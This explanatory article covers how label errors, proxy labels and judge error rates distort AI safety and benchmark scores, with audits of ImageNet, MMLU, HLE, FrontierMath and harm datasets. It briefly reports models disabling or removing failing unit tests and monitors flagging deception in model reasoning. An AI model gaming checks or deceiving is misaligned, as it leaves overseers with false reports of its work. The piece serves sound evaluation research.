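# How wrong or indirect labels distort AI safety evaluations

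## What is ground truth in a safety evaluation, and how can it be wrong?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something its developers or users want to prevent, such as inventing facts or helping with a dangerous request. The result is usually a percentage. To compute it, the evaluator needs a label for each of the system's answers. Researchers call the labels they score against "ground truth".

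"Ground truth" can refer to either of two labels, which may differ. The *true label* of an item records the actual fact, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a response would help someone do harm. Often nobody has observed that fact. The *reference label* is the one the evaluation treats as true. A person or a program assigns it, and both make mistakes. When the two labels differ, the score reflects the labelling error as well as the behaviour of the system under test.

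### One answer, from question to score

SimpleQA tests language models for made-up answers, known as hallucinations, using 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test in enough detail to trace a single answer through the whole process. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions, agencies and programmes in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which presents a corrected version of the test, shows a model answering 8,333.

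A human annotator wrote each question with its answer and a link to a supporting page. Another annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if a ChatGPT-based classifier found that the two answers matched. This process can still miss many problems. A question may be ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Reputable sources may contradict each other, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Some questions have two right answers, such as one asking what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it was there in both 2014 and 2015. Two annotators can also agree because they read the same article. The team required sources from at least two websites, but Wikipedia was among the sources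 for about 3,500 of the questions.

A *judge*, a model or classifier that automatically labels another model's outputs, then compares the answer with the reference and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". It does not check the answer against the UN's records. The original instructions required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure, so the judge marked 8,333 incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, about 1% either way, so the same answer now counts as correct.

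Neither grade shows whether the model made up 8,333, took it from some other UN page, remembered a figure imprecisely, or made a lucky guess. Loosening the rule also makes it easier for a plausible but invented figure to be marked correct. Another question asks for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the revised reference accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, a range of more than 200,000.

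The borders between grades also cause trouble, because evaluations draw them in different places. Under Wei and colleagues' definitions, an answer that gives only part of the reference without contradicting it can count as "not attempted". The judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which uses the same three grades, counts incomplete answers as "incorrect". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

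Such choices affect the reported score. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The answer "25" counts as a hallucination under SimpleQA's original last-figure rule, but not if it is graded as partially correct.

### Where reference labels come from

SimpleQA relies on annotators and a judge, but many evaluations use a simpler method. They have an *answer key*, the fixed set of reference answers that comes with a benchmark, and a program that checks for an exact match. The reference answers are often written by experts or taken from a human examination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024 and found that 81% used exact matching and 41% used no other scoring method. Exact matching suits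 multiple choice, but in free text it rejects correct answers that use different words. Some evaluators therefore use text overlap, which counts the words that the answer and the reference share and treats the answer as correct above some threshold. Overlap is easy to compute, but "he was governor in 1949" and "he was never governor in 1949" overlap almost completely even though they contradict each other.

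When people have to read the answers, evaluators often hire crowd workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk because experts are expensive. These workers vary considerably in skill, and Diochnos (2026) discusses them in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* as sources with different levels of reliability. Evaluators can instead train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, but it tends to learn the labellers' mistakes along with their judgement. In tests of harmful answers, the automatic labeller can be even cruder, such as a program that searches the response for a fixed refusal phrase.

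A language model acting as judge is more flexible, since it can follow a rubric, a written grading scheme with explicit criteria for each mark. This is attractive because, according to the research institute RAND, naive automatic metrics and costly human grading hold back open-ended evaluation. Bean and colleagues found such judges in only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed, but their sample ends in 2024. A 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

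For computer code, evaluators use unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A pass shows only that the code works on those inputs. The same guide warns that models sometimes disable or remove failing checks.

To produce "weak" labels, an analyst writes many rules of thumb, such as "mark the message abusive if it contains one of these words", and a statistical model combines their votes into one label per item. Snorkel is the best-known system of this type. Diochnos notes that labels from such sources may be both noisy and systematically biased. The bias is harder to correct, because rules that make the same mistake will outvote a rule that gets the item right.

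These sources can also be combined. In AA-Omniscience, an automated agent writes the questions and the answer key from published documents, and one of Google's Gemini models does the grading. Jackson and colleagues chose that grader because it agreed better with manual grading than the alternatives they tried. Some check of this kind is unavoidable. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with checking claims in long AI-written research reports, puts the benchmark before the checker because nobody can measure how good an automatic checker is without reliable labels. A *trusted set* is a small sample with labels good enough to treat as true. Many papers call it a "calibration set", a name unrelated to calibration in the sense defined below.

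### Measuring a labeller

Suppose a judge and a trusted source both label the same 1,000 responses to harmful requests, with "positive" meaning harmful. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Judge marks harmful | Judge marks harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, written q1, is the share of truly positive items that the judge marks positive, here 180 of 200, or 0.90. *Specificity*, written q0, is the share of truly negative items that the judge marks negative, here 760 of 800, or 0.95. Some papers use the true-positive rate, which is q1, and the false-positive rate, which is 1 − q0.

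Youden's index, *J*, combines the two:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

Here J is 0.85. J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer positive, so that q1 = 1, q0 = 0 and J = 0. J is more informative than plain accuracy for this purpose, because a judge that called all 1,000 responses harmless would be 80% accurate but have a J of 0.

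Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of truly harmful and truly harmless responses that the judge marks correctly. *Precision* is the share of responses marked harmful that really are harmful, here 180 of 220, or 0.82. *Negative predictive value* is the share of responses marked harmless that really are harmless, here 760 of 780, or 0.97. Precision and negative predictive value depend on how common harmful responses are as well as on the judge. If the same judge sees 1,000 responses of which only 20 are harmful, it will on average mark 18 of those and 49 harmless ones as harmful. Its precision falls to 0.27, with no change in q1 or q0.

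What it means for a judge to be "highly sensitive" depends on which class is "positive". Lee and colleagues treat correct answers as the positive class, so a highly sensitive judge is generous. In a jailbreak test the positive class is the harmful response, so a highly sensitive judge is severe.

Safety evaluations report several other quantities, and each takes reference labels as its input.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures miscalibration as a single number. To compute it, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

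A detector is a program that scores how likely each answer is to have some property, such as being a hallucination. Its *AUROC* is the chance that it scores a random answer with the property higher than a random answer without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts to obtain a harmful answer that the judge labels successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the "oracle" criterion, the rule that determines whether a response really is undesirable. Evaluators want to know the rate under the oracle, which is 20% in the table, but they can usually see only the rate under the judge, which is 22%.

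### Random, class-conditional and correlated error

A pair of labellers can have the same number of mistakes and do very different damage, depending on where the mistakes fall.

*Random error* is equally likely to affect any item, regardless of its true label or which system produced it, so q1 and q0 are equal. A clerk who hits the wrong key on one form in twenty makes this type of error.

With *class-conditional error*, the error rate depends only on the true label. The judge in the table misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its error is class-conditional if those two rates hold for every response, whatever its length and whichever model wrote it. Diochnos gives the usual condition for learning from such labels, which is that the two error rates add up to less than one (equivalently, J > 0). Describing the error for more than two grades requires a table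 of the probabilities that each true grade is labeled as each other grade. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this table a noise transition matrix.

*Correlated error* varies with something else in the evaluation, either the output, score or identity of the system under test, or the errors of another labeller. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful because they were phrased unusually. The same mistake was rare on other models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic or wordy phrasing influences which of two sources language models judge to be safer. Their error rate therefore differs between systems that apologise a lot and systems that don't.

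An evaluator needs a separate 2-by-2 table for each model to tell these last two faults apart. The 40 false alarms in the combined table could be spread evenly over ten models' responses or all come from one model's, and the totals would be the same.

Running the judge repeatedly does not solve the problem either. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade each response ten times at a high randomness setting, then read the responses on which it disagreed with itself most. One concerned how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour; the reference answer was 200 and the model had answered 180. Repeated grading is a good way to find borderline answers like this, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes all ten times. The disagreements also clustered on particular kinds of answer, so they were not strictly random error.

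Instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a labeling mistake varies from item to item, falls between class-conditional and correlated error. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. In an evaluation, this noise becomes correlated error if the feature that causes the mistakes also varies with what is being compared. For example, obscure questions with unreliable reference answers may affect every model equally, but their errors are correlated with a hallucination detector's scores if the detector also scores obscure questions highest.

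### Proxies

A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. A *proxy label* records something easier to observe than what the evaluator wants to know. The program that searches for refusal phrases may always be right about whether one is present. But a response can open with an apology and go on to give dangerous instructions, and another can contain no refusal phrase because it complies with a harmless request. Chouldechova and colleagues give the extreme example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is absurd, but precise enough for a judge to apply without error.

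This is why the usual quality checks tend to miss a proxy. If human annotators use the same rubric as the judge, they will agree with it, and its measured sensitivity and specificity will look excellent. The fault shows only when someone labels the items by the question the evaluator meant to ask. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short facts right also gets them right in long answers, so SimpleQA is itself a proxy when used to measure truthfulness in general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that deciding to automate grading can itself push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score.

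### Why a larger test does not remove labelling bias

Every score from a finite test has sampling noise, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 150 harmful prompts and 75 successful attacks. The estimated attack success rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%. With 15,000 prompts and the same success rate, the interval would be roughly 49% to 51%.

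Labelling bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The judge in the table marks 22% of responses as harmful when 20% are. On a million responses with the same mix, it would still mark about 22%, and the interval would narrow around that figure. Random labelling errors also bias the rate unless equal numbers of items are mislabelled in each direction.

A confidence interval that treats the reference labels as true covers only sampling uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that just 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Judges cost so little to run that an evaluator can often label enough responses to make sampling uncertainty negligible. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's error is class-conditional and the evaluator corrects for it, the remaining uncertainty also depends on how many responses humans have labelled.

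## How often are benchmark answer keys wrong?

Auditors have found error rates from well under 1% to more than 40% in the benchmarks they checked. Some of that spread comes from the material, since a handwritten digit is easier to label than a problem in algebraic geometry, but the rates also depend a lot on how closely the auditors looked. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath, once estimated the test's error rate at about 1 in 20, but later corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

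Correcting an answer key has nearly always raised scores. This is partly because wrong keys tend to penalise good answers, and partly because of how auditors choose which items to check.

### The first audits: ImageNet and MMLU

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first broad count of these errors. It examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, which contains simple sketches. In ImageNet, the standard photograph collection in computer vision, the study confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, or about 6%.

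QuickDraw alone has 50 million items, so the team could not check every label by hand. They used a method called *confident learning* to decide which items to check. For each item, a model that was not trained on it assigns a probability to every possible label. The method compares these probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often items of each true class carry each wrong label, and from that the total number of errors. If the estimate is 300, the method picks the 300 items whose given label is least probable compared with the most probable alternative. Five crowd workers then looked at each picked item, and the team counted an error if fewer than three of them accepted the given label. On average, 51% of the items they checked were wrong.

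Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, although their paper's title says that label errors destabilise benchmarks. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking changed greatly. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th when the labels were corrected, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. To find out when this would affect rankings on a whole test set, the team removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share reached about 9%. In the real test set it was 2.9%, counting only images for which the workers checking the labels agreed on a new one.

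Confident learning also missed many label errors. Experts looked at 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and judged 16% of them mislabelled. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of those additional errors, the given label and another label both fitted the image.

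MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to virology, got a similar check three years later. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its source. Weighting the subjects by size, the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error.

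The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C counts as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

Ten leading models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on Virology as a whole, but between 0.86 and 0.93 on its sound questions. Gema and colleagues also report large changes of rank, such as Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to first. These deserve some scepticism because the earlier ranks come from HELM, a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the later ones cover only ten. In Human Sexuality, GPT-4 falls from 0.91 to 0.43 when the faulty questions are removed. Removing them could cause that drop only if more than 80% of all the questions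 were faulty. A difference in the prompt, or in how a program extracted the model's answer, seems a more likely cause.

### Harder tests, higher error rates

By 2025 models were scoring around 95% on many older benchmarks, and developers commonly attributed the remaining mistakes to bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fifteen such benchmarks. They gave samples of each to several leading models and read every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys, dropped questions that didn't have exactly one defensible answer, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

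Reviewers checked 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and dropped 26 and relabelled one. One of the faulty problems refers to ten cattle stalls at the start but twenty at the end. They dropped a larger share of questions from SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark (86 of 250). One of these was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", written by a worker who had to produce an unanswerable question and did so by changing "is" to "isn't".

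The developers' assumption was about half right. Faulty items accounted for 48% of the models' apparent mistakes on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, another arithmetic set, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The faulty items had also hidden real mistakes, which models still made on the cleaned GSM8K at a rate of about five each in 274 questions.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a much harder test, with 2,500 questions across many specialist fields. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba audited every question. Outside specialists and internal reviewers judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the key. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143 that looked fixable. For these revisions, two independent groups of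 experts proposed repairs and internal experts settled the final version. The remaining 689 questions were left uncertain, typically because a decision needed unusual assumptions or expertise the team lacked.

Not all of the 73% had wrong answers. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain ones may be fine. But plenty of answers were plainly wrong. For example, in speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chip routines produce slightly different numerical results, but the theoretical answer is exactly 1.

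Zhai and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 7 to 10 points on the whole test, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer they revised. The table gives the percentages for seven models on the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, verified | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
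| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The order on the full test stays the same, except that the new key breaks a tie. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2 moves from third to first. Fixing the revised questions adds about 34 points on those questions and about 9 points on the full test, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the test's questions had a fault that affected scores.

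The audit used models' answers as evidence in both stages, so the repaired key may favor answers that models tend to produce. Alibaba's Qwen team also took part in the audit, and the table includes a Qwen model, though its gain of 8.2 points is unremarkable.

FrontierMath is harder still to check, because a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI initially estimated that 1 in 20 problems had errors, based on second reviews of a random subsample. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers went through the flags, and Epoch AI released a second version in June. This version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog on the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. The earlier reviewers probably missed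 most of the errors, since a random subsample is unlikely to have contained so few by chance.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical, and reported that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. It gave no before-and-after figures for individual models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part.

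In the original Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each error had made a correct answer count as wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62%, below the 88% Fable 5 reached on the corrected version.

### ImageNet again, and the tests built on it

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and the original label often depended on the search query that had retrieved the picture.

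The 12% figure is twice the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed and well below their expanded estimate of 20%. Much of the difference comes from how each estimate defines an error. The 20% includes images where a second label also fits, and excluding them lowers it to roughly 9%.

With the new labels, general-purpose models that handle both text and images, such as GPT-5.4, gained 5 to 6 points. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2, and the best of them, EVA-02, gained 0.05. Another of these, EfficientNetV2, dropped from third to fifth of the ten models tested. Plausibly, the ImageNet-trained models had learned to reproduce the original labellers' habits, which raised their scores under the old labels. Part of the change in results comes from a more generous scoring rule, which accepts any valid label for an image.

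Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six tests built on ImageNet's classes. They took the images on which two quite different models agreed, and counted how often the label contradicted both. By this measure, the error rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet. The method assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new images as on ImageNet's. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the highest rate, because its makers chose images that classifiers tend to get wrong. When both models give the same wrong answer, the method counts a correct label as an error. ImageNetV2 is a fairer comparison because it imitates ImageNet's collection process, and its rate was 2.4 times ImageNet's.

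### Safety data

Labels of harm are less settled than labels of fact, and auditors have checked fewer of them. The best-known case is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For its "harmless" part, crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot and then compared two of its responses for harm. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to produce a useful reply, and 43.7% were harmful.

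The crowd workers had mostly followed the instructions. Their label records which of two responses is *less* harmful, and sometimes both are harmful. The label becomes wrong when someone reads it as "this response is harmless". An evaluator who tested a harm classifier that way would penalize it for correctly flagging more than two-fifths of the "harmless" responses.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of datasets with absolute labels. CourtGuard is an automated checker that compares content with a written safety policy. Its developers reviewed items that the checker considered violations but the dataset did not, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the checker's reasoning. The rate of changed labels was 14.67% for BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, and 14.44% for ToxicChat, a set of messages from chatbot users. This procedure can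 only change labels from safe to harmful, so the corrected data will make any system look more dangerous than the original data. The auditors also knew the checker's argument when they decided, which may have swayed them.

Checking every label can reveal errors in both directions. Five graduate students from the *ATBench* (2026) project read all 1,000 of its records of AI agents at work. They changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The low rate is encouraging, but the records had already been filtered automatically, and the students were checking their own team's work.

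Other faults appear only when someone reads individual items. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a misbehaviour detector on 24 alignment benchmarks, includes a hand reading of 311 items that lists 89 clear label defects and 46 that depend on interpretation. The 46 include three responses in StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, that deflected the request but still counted as harmful. Such counts give a benchmark's error rate only if the items come from a random sample.

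Each item in the chat part of MSSBench pairs a photograph with a request and is labeled by whether helping is safe in that setting. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found that the photographs in unsafe items tend to be larger, a problem that rereading the labels would not have revealed. A rule that calls an item unsafe if the photograph's longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which ties or beats six of the seven commercial models tested. A score of 80% on this test is therefore no evidence that a model has understood the scene, though nothing shows that those models use image size. On a subset where they removed the size cue, the rule fell to chance and Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 92%.

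### How auditors find errors, and which ones they miss

Expert re-annotation is the most direct method and the slowest, and it also introduces new mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues and the MMLU audit both checked the same 100 mathematics questions and disagreed on one, where an MMLU expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That is a good record for school mathematics, but re-annotation can be much less reliable when checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it, as FrontierMath shows.

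Confident learning is cheaper, but it depends on a model trained on the same kind of labels. If the labellers consistently made the same mistake, the model learns it and predicts it with confidence, so the mislabelled items never reach a reviewer.

A newer approach borrows from educational testing. *Item response theory* models how the chance of a correct answer to a given question rises with the ability of the person taking the test. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. The probability that a model's answer matches the key is

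P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so c is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, roughly the chance of guessing right, and d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model does. On a sound item, even a hard one, d should be close to 1, but when the key is wrong, better models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit its answers better.

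The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective cases, 95% were mislabelled. However, these verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, because a human review of 20,000 items was impractical. The method therefore flags keys that strong models disagree with, and a strong model then decides whether those keys are wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed which items looked suspicious, but all the strong models could still share a mistake. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same attractive wrong option, a correct key produces the same pattern as a wrong one.

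The safety parts of these benchmarks had flag rates of 4% to 7%, compared with under 1% for GSM8K and 32% for the hardest chat comparisons in RM-Bench, a test of models that grade other models. The safety figures exclude many items because the method gets no information from items on which every model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel therefore removed 359 of the 1,050 items in RM-Bench's easiest safety subset before the analysis.

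Strong models can also review keys directly. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) tested this on two datasets of English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two human reviewers first found that about 42% of the translations in each dataset were wrong. Correcting them, along with the list of symbols that the models had to use, raised three models' scores on FOLIO by 11 to 23 points, with the strongest model gaining most. The paper then calculated how much work reviewers could have saved by starting with the translations that a model rejects. They would have needed to read less than 20% of FOLIO to bring it to 90% correct translations, compared with more than 76% if they read in no particular order. This method works because the model rarely rejects a correct translation, but the wrong translations that it accepts stay in the dataset.

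Neither people nor models are reliable enough to label data alone. The ImageNet team showed its annotators images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them. The annotators adopted the model's answer or admitted a mistake in about half of the cases, and kept their own label in the other half.

Many audits save a lot of time by reading only the items where the model was marked wrong. This biases the result, because these audits can find faulty keys that lowered a score by rejecting a right answer, but they miss faulty keys that raised a score because the model made the same mistake as the key.

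Reviewing only the questions a model is marked wrong on can overstate its accuracy. In an invented example, a model matches the key on 900 of 1,000 questions. Reviewers check the 100 failures, find 40 where the model was right, and report a corrected accuracy of 94%. But the model and the key are both wrong on 15 of the 900 matches. The true accuracy is therefore 92.5%, which is higher than the original 90% but lower than the corrected score.

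Vendrow and colleagues reduced the number of missed errors by reading every question that any of several models failed. They would still miss an error if all the models agreed with the wrong key, so they call their counts a lower bound. Such agreement can arise because models often learn from similar data, and some learn from the benchmark's own sources. Land and Bikel found that one grading model, Skywork-Reward V2, matched the key on 78% of the suspected mislabels in preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Wrong keys were raising its score, possibly because it had trained on the same public data from which the benchmarks draw.

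The remedy is to read a random sample of the items nobody had reason to suspect, as Northcutt and colleagues did with 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. In the invented example, someone who read 200 of the 900 matches would find about three shared mistakes. That is too few for a precise correction, but enough to show that 94% is too high.

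## When do label errors change a score or a ranking?

The effect of wrong labels on a score depends on their direction as well as their number. Missed harmful responses lower the measured rate of harm, and false alarms raise it. If there are equal numbers of each, the score is correct even if many labels are wrong.

Suppose that a share θ of a model's responses is truly harmful. The judge marks those correctly with probability q1, its sensitivity, so they contribute θ·q1 to the measured rate. It wrongly marks harmless responses with probability 1 − q0, where q0 is its specificity, and this adds (1 − θ)(1 − q0). On average, the measured rate p is therefore

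p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Subtracting θ gives the bias, which is the share of false alarms minus the share of missed harms:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

The two shares cancel when the true rate equals

θ* = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below θ* and too low when it is above. For the judge in the earlier example of 1,000 responses, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, θ* is one third. That judge overstated a true rate of 20%, but it would report only 56% for a model that is harmful 60% of the time. The same formula works for accuracy if "positive" means a correct answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the accuracy of every model above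 that.

All of this assumes that the judge's error is class-conditional.

### Rare harms

Safety evaluations often measure rare behaviors, for which false alarms matter far more than misses. Suppose a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and only 23% of the flagged responses are harmful.

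If the true rate doubles to 2%, the judge's measured rate rises by only about a fifth, to 4.7%. If the developers eliminate the harm completely, the measured rate is still 3%.

Making the judge more sensitive doesn't help with this. Raising sensitivity to 1.00 would put the measured rate at 4.0%, slightly further from the truth, whereas raising specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 would lower it to 1.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same asymmetry for counts of content that breaks a platform's rules. It also offers a partial defence of inflated rates. Experts who reviewed the false alarms found mostly borderline material, so the inflated figure still tracked something users disliked. That defence would not apply to a judge that reacts to odd phrasing in harmless refusals.

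*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, puts the share of malicious queries in real use at roughly 8%. It calculates that, at this base rate, only 44% of the queries flagged by a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would be malicious. Two of the models tested, Qwen3-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B, had a precision below 50% at the same base rate.

Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from one dataset can't be assumed to hold for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's thinking version. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If half of that dataset had been deceptive, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest conversations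 in it. It did not flag honest responses at that rate in ordinary traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of all responses from GPT-5's thinking version. So either deception was also fairly rare in the dataset, or the honest conversations there were unusually hard to judge.

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor's false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic was 1% for both models. True deception rates of 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5 would then produce the reported figures. Precision would be about 80% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5, and deception would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5, not the 2.3 that the reported figures imply.

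Many harms are much rarer than this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses for reasoning about being tested to 322 for fabricated facts. The rate for disallowed self-harm content was 3.7. A judge that flags only 3.7 responses per 100,000 can't have a false-alarm rate much above that, so its specificity must be over 99.99%. Even with specificity that high, nearly all of the flagged responses could be real cases, or nearly all could be false alarms.

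A reviewer would need to test the judge on about 81,000 harmless responses, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 3.7 per 100,000. Reading the flagged responses is much easier, because a judge that flags responses at that rate would flag only about 26 in a sample of 700,000. Reading them would measure the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, but not how many harmful responses it missed.

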